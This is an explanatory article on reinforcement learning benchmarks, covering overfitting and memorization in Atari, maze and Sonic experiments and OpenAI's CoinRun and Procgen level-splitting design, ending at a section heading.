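# How OpenAI built CoinRun and Procgen to test generalization in reinforcement learning

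## Reinforcement learning, game levels and testing on the training set

CoinRun and Procgen are benchmarks that research groups use to compare methods for training programs to play video games by trial and error. OpenAI released CoinRun, a single platform game, in December 2018, and Procgen, a suite of sixteen small games including CoinRun, in December 2019. Both test whether a program has learned a general skill, such as jumping over gaps, or has memorized what to do at each point of the levels it practised on. Skill and memorization can both produce a high score on the practice levels, but only skill helps on new levels, and both benchmarks can generate a practically unlimited number of those.

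In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, without being shown correct moves. It acts, the game returns a number that measures success, and a learning procedure makes the actions that led to high numbers more likely.

### One level of CoinRun

A CoinRun level starts with a small character at the far left and a coin at the far right. Between them are saws, pacing enemies and chasms, and touching any of these kills the character. The *agent* is the program that controls the character. At each *timestep* it receives one *observation*, a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels centred on the character, and returns one *action*, chosen from a short list of button presses. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. In this line of work it is a neural network that takes in the pixels and outputs a probability for every action. Learning adjusts the network's internal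 numbers, called its parameters.

The *reward* is the number the game returns after each action. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* and gave it only one source of reward, a fixed positive amount for reaching the coin. An *episode* is one attempt, and it ends when the character dies, when it reaches the coin, or after 1,000 timesteps. Each episode therefore earns either the full amount or zero, so an agent's average score over many episodes is proportional to the share of attempts in which it gets the coin.

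With a reward that arrives only at the end, the learning procedure has to work out which earlier actions contributed to it. Most procedures also discount future rewards by multiplying them by a fixed factor for every timestep of delay. Cobbe and colleagues set the factor at 0.999 because a near-perfect player needs between 50 and 500 timesteps to finish a level. At that setting, a coin 500 timesteps away keeps about 61% of its value. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) used 0.99 for one of its agents on *Sonic the Hedgehog*. At that setting, the same coin would keep less than 1% of its value, and the opening moves of a long level would get almost no credit for reaching it.

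Researchers measure the length of training in millions (M) of timesteps. The main CoinRun experiments ran for 256M. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), which announced a competition on *Sonic* levels, equated 1M timesteps with about 18 hours of play, so 256M at that speed would take more than six months of nonstop play.

### Why other fields hold data back

Most machine learning outside games is supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answers, such as photographs marked "cat" or "dog". Before training, the researcher divides the examples into a training set, which the program learns from, and a test set, which the researcher uses only to score the program. The division matters because a large enough network can memorize the label of every training photograph, score perfectly on all of them, and do little better than guessing on new ones. A classifier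 is meant to label photographs that nobody has labelled yet, so the test score is the one that matters.

For a long time, reinforcement learning researchers trained an agent on a game, tested it on the same game, and reported the score. OpenAI's announcement of CoinRun, *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning*, likened this to "testing on your training set". Nichol and colleagues had used nearly the same words eight months earlier.

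They attribute the habit to the available benchmarks. The field's standard collection, the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), consists of Atari 2600 games that differ greatly from one another. Holding back a whole game for testing would mean training an agent on one set of rules and testing it on another, and nobody expected that to go well. Holding back part of a game was awkward too, for reasons covered in the next section. Another cause is probably the way the data is produced. A supervised data set is finite, and splitting it is an obvious step. A reinforcement learning agent produces its own data by playing, and the game can always supply more, so it is easy to overlook that all of it may come from the same few situations.

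Testing an agent in its training environment does no harm if the agent's only job is to play one fixed game under exactly those conditions. It becomes a problem when researchers treat the score as evidence of a broader ability or use it to choose between methods. OpenAI raised the second problem in its contest announcement, saying that such testing favours algorithms that memorize well and have many hyperparameters, which are settings that researchers choose before training and can tune to that one environment.

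Deep reinforcement learning also seldom used regularization, a group of supervised learning techniques that make it harder for a network to fit the peculiarities of its training examples, for instance by penalizing large parameters or switching off random parts of the network during training. In the CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues presume this was because the techniques show no visible benefit when the training and test sets are the same. Regularization can slightly lower an agent's score on the training levels while raising it on new ones, and the gain doesn't show up if the agent is tested only on the training levels.

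### The generalization gap

Once some levels are held back, a subtraction gives the quantity that both benchmarks were built to expose:

*generalization gap = score on training levels − score on test levels*

In an invented example, an agent trains on 500 levels, then gets the coin in 94% of its attempts on those levels and 71% of its attempts on levels it has never seen. Its generalization gap is 94 − 71 = 23 percentage points. A second agent, trained on the same levels with regularization, gets 85% and 80%, a gap of 5 points. The second agent is clearly better on new levels, but anyone who looked only at the training levels would pick the first.

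A large gap is the usual sign of *overfitting*, which means learning features of the training levels that do not help on new ones. The opportunity for it is ample. OpenAI gives the average CoinRun episode as about 100 timesteps, so 256M timesteps make some 2.5 million episodes, and an agent with 500 training levels plays each of them about 5,000 times. (OpenAI writes of "thousands to millions" of visits per level across its experiments. Its own figures give roughly 160 visits with the largest fixed training set, of 16,000 levels, and about 25,000 with the smallest, of 100.)

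The gap can mislead unless it is reported with the test score. A third invented agent that scores 52% on training levels and 50% on new ones has a gap of only 2 points, but it is the worst player of the three. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced Procgen, reports that some of its games showed a small gap only because the agents did badly on both training and new levels.

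The subtraction also assumes that the two sets of levels are equally hard. If the test levels were longer or had more enemies, part of the gap would come from the difference in difficulty. The CoinRun experiments avoid this by drawing both sets from the same distribution, meaning that one generator makes all the levels with the same odds for every choice. Chance is less of a concern because each score in the main CoinRun comparison averages 10,000 episodes. At a success rate near 70%, that leaves a sampling error of under half a percentage point, though separate training runs of the same method differ by more.

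Agents can be tested on new levels with or without further training. The generalization tests in CoinRun and Procgen are *zero-shot*, meaning the agent plays the new levels with its parameters frozen. The *Sonic* benchmark of Nichol and colleagues allowed 1M timesteps of further training on each test level, so its scores reflect both what an agent learned beforehand and how fast it adapts.

### Levels from a number

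A hand-made game has only as many levels as its designers drew, and splitting a few dozen into training and test sets leaves few in each. *Procedural generation* removes this limit by having a program build levels with random choices. The program feeds a whole number, called the *level seed*, to a pseudorandom number generator, which produces a long series of numbers that look random but depend entirely on the seed. The program uses the next number in the series for each decision, such as how many sections the level has, how high a platform stands, or where an obstacle goes. The same seed therefore always gives the same level, and a different seed almost always gives a different one. A training set of 500 levels is then a list of 500 seeds, and any other seed gives a level for testing.

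In Procgen the generator also picks the artwork and backgrounds and decides where and when objects appear. Once it has built a level, the game is deterministic, so the same actions from the same starting point lead to the same result. An agent can therefore do well on a small training set by memorizing it. A list of button presses that wins a level once will win it every time, and a network that recognizes the level from some detail of its scenery can win without learning how to avoid saws. As the number of training levels grows, storing a separate answer for each becomes harder, while a rule such as "jump when a saw is near" works on all of them. In the extreme case, an *unbounded level set*, every episode draws a fresh random seed, so levels almost never repeat and the agent has no fixed set to memorize. Its training score then measures how well it plays new levels.

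Other researchers had tested agents this way before OpenAI did. The CoinRun paper credits two studies from 2018. Justesen and colleagues generated levels for several small video games and found that agents overfitted to the kind of levels they trained on. Zhang and colleagues found that agents could memorize large numbers of generated mazes.

### The learning algorithm and the two networks

OpenAI's baseline experiments, which give others results to compare their own methods against, use one learning algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes how PPO alternates between playing with the current policy and making several passes over the record of that play. These passes raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lower the probability of the others. A clipping rule removes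 the benefit of moving any action's probability far from its old value in a single round, because large jumps tend to ruin a policy that was working. OpenAI had made PPO its default reinforcement learning algorithm, citing its ease of use and good performance.

The policy network came in two main designs. Both are convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across a picture and pass the results through successive layers. *Nature-CNN* has three convolutional layers and is named after the journal *Nature*, where Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published it in 2015 as part of their work on Atari games. It remained a common choice for the ALE.

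*IMPALA-CNN* is the deeper design. It comes from IMPALA, a DeepMind system for spreading training over many machines, which Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) tested with a small network and a larger one of 15 convolutional layers. OpenAI took the convolutional part of the larger network and trained it with PPO. It is a residual network, in which shortcuts add the input of a block of layers to its output, making deep networks easier to train. The two networks in the IMPALA paper differ mainly in depth, since the smaller has only two convolutional layers but 1.2 million parameters, compared with 1.6 million in the larger.

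### From *Sonic* to Procgen

OpenAI developed Procgen in three steps over twenty months. Christopher Hesse and John Schulman, who was also the first author of the PPO paper, worked on all three. The first step came in April 2018. The Retro Contest, in which algorithms competed on *Sonic* levels that OpenAI had made for it, ran from 5 April to 5 June. On 10 April, Nichol and colleagues published the accompanying benchmark, which divides the levels of the original games into a training set and a test set. Agents struggled to generalize from the few levels available, and progress was hard to measure.

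In December 2018, CoinRun replaced the commercial game with a much simpler one and the hand-made levels with generated ones. That solved the shortage of levels, but most of the evidence still came from one style of game. In its *Procgen Benchmark* announcement of 3 December 2019, OpenAI conceded that CoinRun was probably not representative of all the difficulties an agent must face. Procgen kept CoinRun and added fifteen more games, each with its own level generator.

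## How Atari scores could reward memorization

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) connects a learning program to an emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The program receives the screen image, presses the buttons and collects the points. Bellemare, Naddaf, Veness and Bowling introduced the ALE in 2013, and other researchers later used it in hundreds of papers. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues reviewed that work and proposed changes. They credited the ALE's success to its games, which are varied and challenging for people, and which were made by people outside the field, so no researcher could design them to suit a favoured method.

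In a typical experiment, a researcher trains a new network on each of up to 60 games and scores it on that same game. Training on each game usually lasts 200M frames, about 38 days of play at normal speed. ALE agents commonly hold each action for four frames, so this is 50M timesteps. The ALE is meant to measure general competence, and the algorithm does have to handle every game without being told anything about it, but each trained agent is tested only on the game it practised on.

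Bellemare and his co-authors chose hyperparameters on five games before running the algorithm on the others. This checks whether the settings work on unfamiliar games, but the agents still train from scratch on each one. Later researchers followed the practice inconsistently, according to Machado and colleagues, and some tuned their settings separately for every game.

Holding back part of a single game for testing was harder. An Atari game has no level seed to vary. Each episode begins in the same state, and an agent usually has to get through the earlier levels to reach the later ones. The source code is not public, so researchers could not simply write new levels. Many games had alternative modes that change the rules or the graphics, but researchers could not use them through the ALE until Machado and colleagues added support.

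### High scores without looking at the screen

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers, and the original ALE added none, so almost every game is deterministic. A program can exploit this to collect points without responding to the picture.

Suppose a program plays a shooting game by pressing buttons at random and recording its presses. A missile destroys its ship at timestep 40, when it has 50 points. In the next episode, the program replays the recorded presses up to timestep 38, which brings the game to exactly the same position as before, then tries a random press and happens to move left. The missile misses, and the ship survives to timestep 65 and earns 90 points, so the program replaces the old list of presses with the new one. If the change had led to an earlier death, the program would have kept the old list. After many thousands of rounds, the program has a long list of presses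 that earns a high score without having learned anything about missiles.

Some of Machado's co-authors had built an algorithm of this kind, called the Brute. It stores every sequence it has tried as a branch of a tree, along with the points earned on the way. It follows the best branch so far and occasionally inserts a random press to look for a better one. Because the game is deterministic, the Brute needs to try a press only once at a given moment to learn what it leads to.

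Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with Deep Q-Networks (DQN), the 2015 DeepMind algorithm that first reached human-level scores on a large share of the Atari games. DQN trains a network to estimate how many points each action will eventually bring and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. After 50M frames of *Space Invaders*, the Brute averaged 1,432 points and DQN averaged 673. The Brute also won at *Asterix* but lost at the other three games they tried. Bellemare and others had reported in 2015 that, under a different protocol, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

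The Brute's worst result was in *Freeway*, where the player guides a chicken across several lanes of traffic and scores only on reaching the far side. The Brute scored 1.1, while DQN scored 32.2. Random presses probably complete a crossing too rarely to guide the search.

### Random starts and sticky actions

Researchers had noticed the problem early and tried various ways to add randomness to the games, including varying the starting point. Mnih and colleagues, who created DQN, had the agent do nothing for a random number of timesteps at the start of each test episode. Nair and colleagues instead started test episodes at points picked from recordings of human play.

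Machado and colleagues found both methods too weak, because the game is still deterministic once the episode starts. A program like the Brute can keep a separate list for each starting point and still do well. Waiting at the start also makes no difference in some games, such as *Freeway*. Human starts make scores hard to compare. For example, an agent that takes over a game of *Pong* halfway through can't reach the full 21 points.

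They recommended *sticky actions* instead. At each step the emulator ignores the agent's new choice with some probability *s* and repeats the previous action:

*executed action = the agent's choice with probability 1 − s, the previously executed action with probability s*

They set *s* to 0.25. A new action then takes effect at once 75% of the time, one frame late 19% of the time, and later still in the remaining 6%. A memorized list that switches buttons 20 times has a 0.75<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.3%, chance of making every switch on time. One late switch can leave the ship slightly out of place, and the rest of the list works only from the original position. An agent that watches the screen can correct for the delay. In *Q\*bert*, where a wrong jump off the pyramid loses a life, it can even cancel a risky move by choosing a new action before landing at the edge.

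Machado and colleagues tried this on five games. The average scores below were measured after 50M frames of training, with and without sticky actions.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
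| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute's scores collapsed, while DQN's hardly changed. Hausknecht and Stone had seen a similar contrast in 2015 with networks evolved on 61 Atari games. Networks evolved in deterministic games did much worse when the games included mild randomness, including a form equivalent to sticky actions. Networks evolved with some randomness held up better, though they scored lower in the deterministic games.

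So DQN was not replaying a memorized sequence of button presses. This doesn't show whether it had learned anything that would carry over to a different level, because sticky actions don't change the scenery, the enemies or their positions.

### Mazes that networks learned by heart

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) tried to answer that question in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted full control over the game, so instead of using Atari they wrote a generator of small mazes in which an agent collects objects worth positive points and avoids objects worth negative ones. A level seed determines each maze, and they scaled the points so that the best possible total was always 2.1. They trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes while a separate process repeatedly tested the current network on mazes outside the training set.

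In the simplest type of maze, agents with convolutional networks reached the full 2.1 on their training levels whatever the size of the set. On new levels, their average was −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000. (These averages cover the three agents with the best training scores in each setting.)

They also measured how much an agent could memorize. For each object in each training maze, they chose at random, with equal odds, whether its points would be positive or negative, and kept that choice fixed for the maze. An object's appearance therefore didn't indicate its value, so an agent could score well only by remembering which objects were good in each maze. The agents scored 2.0 out of 2.1 on 1,000 such mazes, but only 1.2 on 10,000, as the networks began to run out of capacity. In both cases, the agents scored below zero on new, ordinary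 mazes.

Zhang and colleagues then tried the Atari remedies on the simplest mazes. Starting each training episode at a random spot raised test scores only a little, as did sticky actions with the same 0.25 probability. With either or both, agents could still fit mazes with random rewards almost perfectly. The remedies also failed to reveal overfitting. When the researchers trained agents normally and added the randomness only when scoring them on their training mazes, badly overfitted agents kept high scores. Whatever the probability of sticky actions, an agent trained on 10 mazes scored nearly the same as one trained on 10,000, although only the first failed on new mazes.

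The difference from the Brute lies in what the two programs store. The Brute's list depends on the exact moment of each press, so a delay ruins it. A network stores a response to each picture. If a repeated action pushes the agent one square off its route, it is still in a maze it knows, and the picture there resembles many it saw in training. Sticky actions therefore catch programs that ignore the screen, and miss networks that have learned the screens of a few levels. (Randomness is not useless everywhere. In CoinRun, Cobbe and colleagues found that overriding some of the agent's actions with random ones during training did help on new levels.)

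Zhang and colleagues concluded that researchers should separate training levels from test levels even when the game contains randomness. They named OpenAI's new platform for classic console games, which the *Sonic* benchmark uses, as a promising example.

### Other modes and other levels

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, tested real Atari games instead of purpose-built mazes, using the alternative modes that the ALE had just begun to support. They call each combination of a mode and a difficulty setting a "flavour" of a game. The ALE had 414 flavours across 48 games, fewer than ten per game on average, which is enough to test an agent but too few to train on as one can with generated levels.

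They trained DQN for 50M frames on the default flavour of four games, then tested it on nine other flavours with no further training. For comparison, they also trained a new agent from scratch on each of the nine. The transferred agent did worse than the new one on eight of them. On the ninth, a hard version of *Freeway*, both scored practically nothing. In another version of *Freeway*, the only change is that some cars speed up and slow down. The transferred agent scored 15.8 on it, down from 31.4 on the default flavour, while the agent trained on that version scored 29.9. In *Space Invaders*, the transferred agent scored between a fifth and about a third as many points as a newly trained one.

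Those drops may have occurred because the agent memorized details of the default game, or because it learned that game properly but never met the new conditions. *Freeway* gives the best evidence for memorization. Farebrother and colleagues tested the agent on the other flavours after every 500,000 frames of training, and on two of them its score rose and then fell as training continued. Lack of exposure would explain a low score from the start, but not the loss of an ability the agent already had. The other games did not show such a clear rise and fall.

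Regularization during training raised most of the transferred scores, for example from 15.8 to 20.6 on the version of *Freeway* with changing speeds, but it lowered the *Breakout* score from 43.4 to 31.0. Outside *Freeway*, training from scratch still worked better than transferring the regularized agent.

*Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018) got closer to the design OpenAI later used. The researchers took four games from General Video Game AI (GVG-AI), a framework for building small games, and wrote a level generator for each. In their version of *Zelda*, the player must find a key and leave through a door without being killed. An agent trained on a single hand-made level scored 6.97 out of 8 on that level. On the four other hand-made levels it scored between −0.58 and 0.07, and on three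 of them it did worse than an agent that pressed buttons at random. An agent trained on four of the levels scored high on all four but only 1.91 on the fifth.

When every episode used a newly generated level, agents learned to play new levels from the same generator but did worse on hand-made ones. After 100M steps, one such agent averaged 4.38 on new generated levels of *Zelda*, where the maximum was 6.87, but its scores on the hand-made levels ranged from 2.49 down to −0.29. In *Frogs*, where the player crosses roads and rivers, agents trained on the hardest generated levels learned nothing, so the researchers made levels harder after each win and easier after each loss. These agents won 57% of the hard generated levels and none of the hand-made ones. They had probably overfitted to the generator, which leaves out some layouts found in the hand-made levels. For example, one hand-made *Frogs*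 level starts the player in a river, which the generator never does.

In the CoinRun paper, Cobbe and colleagues cite two more studies from the same year. They describe how Packer and colleagues made normally fixed physical parameters adjustable in six classic control problems, then tested agents inside and outside the ranges used in training. In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) also found overfitting in simulated control tasks. It faded once the training conditions were varied enough, but persisted more when agents had to work from natural images.

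### How far the evidence reached

By the end of 2018, researchers had shown that a program could get a high ALE score by memorizing button presses. Neural networks could memorize a thousand mazes even when the rewards followed no rule, and sticky actions did not reveal this memorization. DQN agents did badly when the rules of their Atari game changed. None of this proved that the leading Atari agents owed their scores to memorization. The maze experiments showed only that networks could memorize, and Farebrother and colleagues had tested one algorithm on four games.

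In the Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues say the evidence "raises the possibility that overfitting pervades classic benchmarks" such as the ALE. They are firmer about the remedies, saying that sticky actions address the problem only superficially because agents still encounter nearly identical states. They supported this with an experiment that gave agents a fixed sequence of levels, roughly as in an Atari game, but they used OpenAI's Procgen games rather than Atari games. Researchers could not settle the question on the ALE itself because it had no new levels of the same kind on which to test an agent.

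Some would argue that memorization is not a problem, because reinforcement learning as textbooks define it has no separate training and test stages, and an agent that only has to play the game it trained on is not harmed by memorizing it. Zhang and colleagues also defend memorization up to a point. They compare it to riding a bicycle by muscle memory, which works well until someone reverses the handlebars, after which relearning can take months. They think the routine is still worth having if the rider can notice when it fails and learn again.

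The Brute weakens this defence for the ALE. If the only aim were a high score on an unchanging game, the Brute would have been the best Atari method of its day on most of the games. It also met the ALE's main condition, since the same algorithm played every game without advance knowledge of it. Yet nobody accepted it as a solution. Machado and colleagues changed the ALE so that the Brute would fail, arguing that a program can seldom reproduce an exact sequence of states and actions outside the ALE.

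A narrower defence is that ALE scores measure the learning algorithm rather than the trained agent. This is partly right. In most of the altered flavours that Farebrother and colleagues tried, DQN could learn the game from scratch, so the algorithm worked even though its trained agents did not transfer. But training scores can also fail to rank algorithms correctly. Zhang and colleagues compared convolutional networks with plainer ones that lack sliding pattern detectors. After training on 1,000 mazes, both scored 2.1 on the training levels, but on new mazes the convolutional networks averaged 2.0 and the plainer ones 1.6.

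Researchers had also claimed that their agents could do more than succeed at one fixed game. The 2015 DQN paper said that agents facing such problems must learn to "generalize past experience to new situations". In 2025, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues quoted that sentence in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* and set out to test it.

### Atari agents on altered games

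Their tool was HackAtari, which a largely overlapping group at the Technical University of Darmstadt had presented a year earlier (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024). It modifies games without their source code by changing the console's memory while a game is running. In *Freeway*, for example, overwriting ten memory cells with zeros turns all the cars black.

*Pong* shows why such changes are useful. The computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent can learn to follow that paddle instead of the ball and still win. To check for this, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent stand still after each of its returns, which removes the clue without making the game harder. They trained agents with PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI's baselines, and compared them with a few human players.

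| Altered game | PPO, original game | PPO, altered game | PPO trained on altered game | People, original | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*, opponent stands still after its return | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| *Freeway*, all cars one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| *Kangaroo*, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
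| *Boxing*, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |

The first three rows are the strongest evidence of memorization. In those games, a PPO agent trained on the altered version played it as well as the original agent played the original, so the altered version could still be learned. In *Kangaroo*, even an agent trained on the altered game scored nothing, probably because there were no enemies to punch and so hardly any points to learn from. The original agent's zero is therefore weak evidence of memorization. In *Boxing*, the human players got worse too. The study was also small, with as few as three people per game and only 10M frames of training for the agents.

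Blüml and colleagues answered some of these objections. They tested published agents from several algorithms on about 30 alterations of 17 games. The agents had all been trained for 200M frames with the sticky-action setting that Machado and colleagues had recommended. All the algorithms lost a significant part of their scores. The researchers then chose one alteration in each of 15 games and recruited players online, who practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for 15 minutes, and then played the altered version for another 15. (The paper gives the number of players as both 128 and 134.) People did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust of the image-based agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of them, and the other image-based agents did worse.

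The comparison between people and agents is imperfect. Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 alterations partly because most agents did badly on them, so the results don't show how often an arbitrary change would hurt an agent's performance. People always played the altered version last, after half an hour of practice, which may explain some of their improvement. They also had a lifetime of experience with moving objects, while the agents started with none.

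Even with those reservations, the suspicion that Atari scores can reward memorization has held up fairly well. The agents relied on details of the original game that a person would ignore or quickly manage without, as PPO did with the opposing paddle in *Pong*. They had not simply memorized sequences of button presses, since sticky actions were on throughout their training. The effect of the alterations varied by agent. IMPALA's average over the 17 games was still above that of expert human players after the alterations, but it had a larger network than the other image-based agents, so the experiment can't show whether the network or the training method made it more robust. Agents given a list of objects and their positions instead of raw pixels were barely affected by changes of colour, but most of them still did badly when the rules changed.

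Testing on altered games also does not measure a generalization gap in the strict sense, because the altered version may be easier or harder than the original. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that their alterations lack a common scale of difficulty, which makes the size of a drop in performance hard to interpret. A fair comparison requires a game with enough levels of the same kind to divide between training and testing.

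## The Sonic benchmark and the 2018 Retro Contest

*Sonic the Hedgehog* is a series of platform games in which the player runs and jumps through each level. The levels share the same rules and controls but differ in layout, which makes the series easier to divide between training and testing than an Atari game. In April 2018, Alex Nichol, Vicki Pfau, Christopher Hesse, Oleg Klimov and John Schulman of OpenAI split the levels of three *Sonic* games into a training set and a test set. The games' designers had made every level by hand, so the researchers had only a few dozen to use.

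### Gym Retro

The researchers connected learning programs to the games with their own software package, Gym Retro, which does for several consoles what the ALE does for the Atari 2600. It runs each game in an emulator and uses a few extra files. Save states are snapshots of the console, usually taken at the start of a level, so an agent can practise on any level without completing the earlier ones. A data file lists where the console's memory holds values such as the score, and a scenario file uses those values to define the reward and the end of an episode.

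OpenAI released a first version of Gym Retro with the contest announcement. It added 30 games for the Sega Genesis, the console *Sonic* was made for, to 62 of the ALE's Atari games. Genesis games tend to have many levels with the same physics and objects in different arrangements, so OpenAI thought they were good for studying whether agents can transfer what they learn. The full version came out on 25 May 2018 with over 1,000 games, according to OpenAI's *Gym Retro* (2018). OpenAI hoped to use it later to study the harder problem of generalizing from one game to another. The Farama Foundation now maintains a successor called Stable-Retro (cited in *FootsiesGym*, 2026).

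### How the levels were split

A *Sonic* game consists of zones, each with its own scenery and objects, and each zone has up to three acts. Acts in the same zone look alike but have different layouts. Nichol and colleagues treated each act as a level. They left out acts that contained only a boss fight or did not fit their reward rule, which left 58 levels.

OpenAI chose the test levels by randomly selecting zones with more than one act, then randomly selecting one act from each. This gave 11 test levels and 47 training levels. For example, Act 2 of Green Hill Zone is a test level, while Acts 1 and 3 are training levels. The test levels therefore contain mostly familiar objects and textures in new layouts. Holding out whole zones would have been a harder test.

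Researchers may train an agent on the 47 training levels for as long as they like. The agent then gets 1M timesteps to train on each test level, without carrying anything over between test levels. Nichol and colleagues chose the 1M-timestep limit to make the benchmark easier than zero-shot testing but harder than testing with unlimited practice. With unlimited practice, an agent could learn each test level from scratch and would not need earlier experience.

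### How an agent earns its score

An episode ends when Sonic loses a life, reaches a set point near the end of the level, or has played for 4,500 timesteps, which is five minutes. The reward depends mainly on how far to the right he has got. Nichol and colleagues scaled it so that reaching the end is worth 9,000 points in every level, however long the level is, and added a bonus of up to 1,000 points for speed:

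*episode score = 9,000 × share of the distance covered + bonus*

*bonus = 1,000 × (1 − t / 4,500) if the agent finishes at timestep t, otherwise 0*

An agent that finishes a level in 1,500 timesteps gets 9,000 + 667 = 9,667 points, and one that dies a third of the way through gets 3,000. The score for a test level is the average over all episodes in the 1M timesteps, including the early ones, so an agent that learns quickly scores higher than one that learns slowly, even if they end up equally good. The final score is the average over the 11 test levels.

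Rewarding distance gives the agent constant feedback, but the feedback can mislead it. In Act 2 of Labyrinth Zone, the player has to turn back to the left before going on, and an average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to start making progress again. The agent loses reward during that time. Nichol and colleagues rewarded their own agents only for reaching new maximum distances, which removed the penalty for turning back but still gave the agents no hint about when to do it.

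The benchmark also includes a mild form of sticky actions, in which each new action has a 25% chance of taking effect one frame late but is never delayed longer.

### Baseline scores

Nichol and colleagues first trained agents on each test level from scratch, using PPO and Rainbow, a successor to DQN with several later improvements. They also wrote a simple algorithm called JERK, short for "Just Enough Retained Knowledge", which, like the Brute, does not use the screen image. JERK runs right while jumping at random, goes left for a while when it stops gaining points, and replays its best action sequences more and more often as its time runs out. Because the game contains some randomness, it keeps an average score for every sequence it replays.

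They then tried *joint training*, in which one network learns all 47 training levels at once before being fine-tuned separately on each test level. For PPO, they ran 188 copies of the game in parallel, four per level.

For comparison, four people practised on the training levels for two hours and then played each test level for one hour.

| Player | Trained on the 47 levels first? | Average over the 1M timesteps | Score at the end |
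|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | 1,489 | 1,755 |
| JERK | No | 1,904 | 2,307 |
| Rainbow | No | 2,749 | 3,706 |
| Rainbow, joint | Yes | 2,969 | 3,704 |
| PPO, joint | Yes | 3,128 | 3,926 |
| People | Two hours | 7,438 (one hour of play) | |

Joint training doubled PPO's average and raised its score on 10 of the 11 test levels, so the agents clearly carried something over from the training levels. But joint PPO was only slightly better than Rainbow trained from scratch, as Nichol and colleagues acknowledged. Joint training gave Rainbow a small head start that disappeared by the end of the 1M timesteps. All the agents scored far below people who had played each level for about a twentieth as long.

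More than half of joint PPO's lead over Rainbow in average score came from a single level, Green Hill Zone Act 2, where it scored 8,769 and Rainbow scored 6,332. This was the only test level on which any agent beat the human average. Joint PPO did worse than Rainbow on five of the other ten levels. JERK, which didn't use the screen images, outscored every neural network on three of the 11 levels. On Hydrocity Zone Act 1, it scored 2,613 and the best network scored 1,250.

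Nichol and colleagues also tested the joint PPO network at several points during its training. After about 50M timesteps, its scores on the training levels kept improving, but starting from later checkpoints no longer led to higher scores on the test levels. They describe this as the point where the network starts to overfit. Its zero-shot scores barely improved after the first few million timesteps.

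When they announced CoinRun later that year, Cobbe and colleagues wrote that agents trained on the *Sonic* benchmark were "great at the training levels" but did badly on the test levels without further practice. In fact, the agents did well on only some of the training levels, so they had trouble with *Sonic* itself as well as with new levels. The joint PPO network finished with an average of 5,084 on its training levels, scoring above 9,000 on nine of them and below 2,000 on another nine.

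### The Retro Contest

The contest used the same scoring and limit of 1M timesteps, but on new levels OpenAI had made for it. Contestants could train their agents on anything beforehand. They submitted their code, and OpenAI's machines ran it on each hidden level for up to 12 hours. OpenAI reported that 923 teams registered and 229 submitted solutions, about 20 times each on average.

OpenAI used two hidden test sets. During the contest, a public leaderboard ranked submissions on five rough levels that its staff had made with a level editor. Contestants saw their scores and videos of their agents playing, so they could adjust their methods to those five levels without training on them. OpenAI therefore based the final ranking on 11 other levels made by skilled level designers, and ran the ten leading entries on them three times each to reduce the effect of chance.

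Dharmaraja, a team of six that included researchers from Alibaba and Nanjing University, won with a score of 4,692 out of a theoretical maximum of 10,000. The team used joint PPO, but gave its agent colour images instead of greyscale, let it choose from more button combinations, and added a reward for reaching screens it had not seen before. A team called mistake came second with 4,446, using a modified Rainbow that had no prior training on other levels. Alexandre Borghi came third with 4,430. He also used joint PPO, with extra training levels from the *Sonic* games for two other consoles.

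On the same levels, OpenAI's joint PPO baseline scored 4,070, and Rainbow without prior training scored 3,498. After two months of work by more than 200 teams, the best entry was 15% better than a baseline OpenAI had published at the start. The leading methods were all adjusted versions of existing algorithms. OpenAI was surprised that some were only tuned copies of its baselines, and saw this as a sign of how much hyperparameters matter.

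Nichol and colleagues had worried that tricks specific to *Sonic* might beat general methods, so OpenAI was encouraged that the winning entries used general methods. Such tricks could still help, though. In *sonic rl*, the contestant flyyufelix (2018) trained an image classifier to recognize which of the 27 training zones a new level most resembled. His program then started from a network that had specialized in that zone. This raised his leaderboard score from just above 4,000 to about 5,500, which put him fifth on the public leaderboard.

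### Why progress was hard to measure

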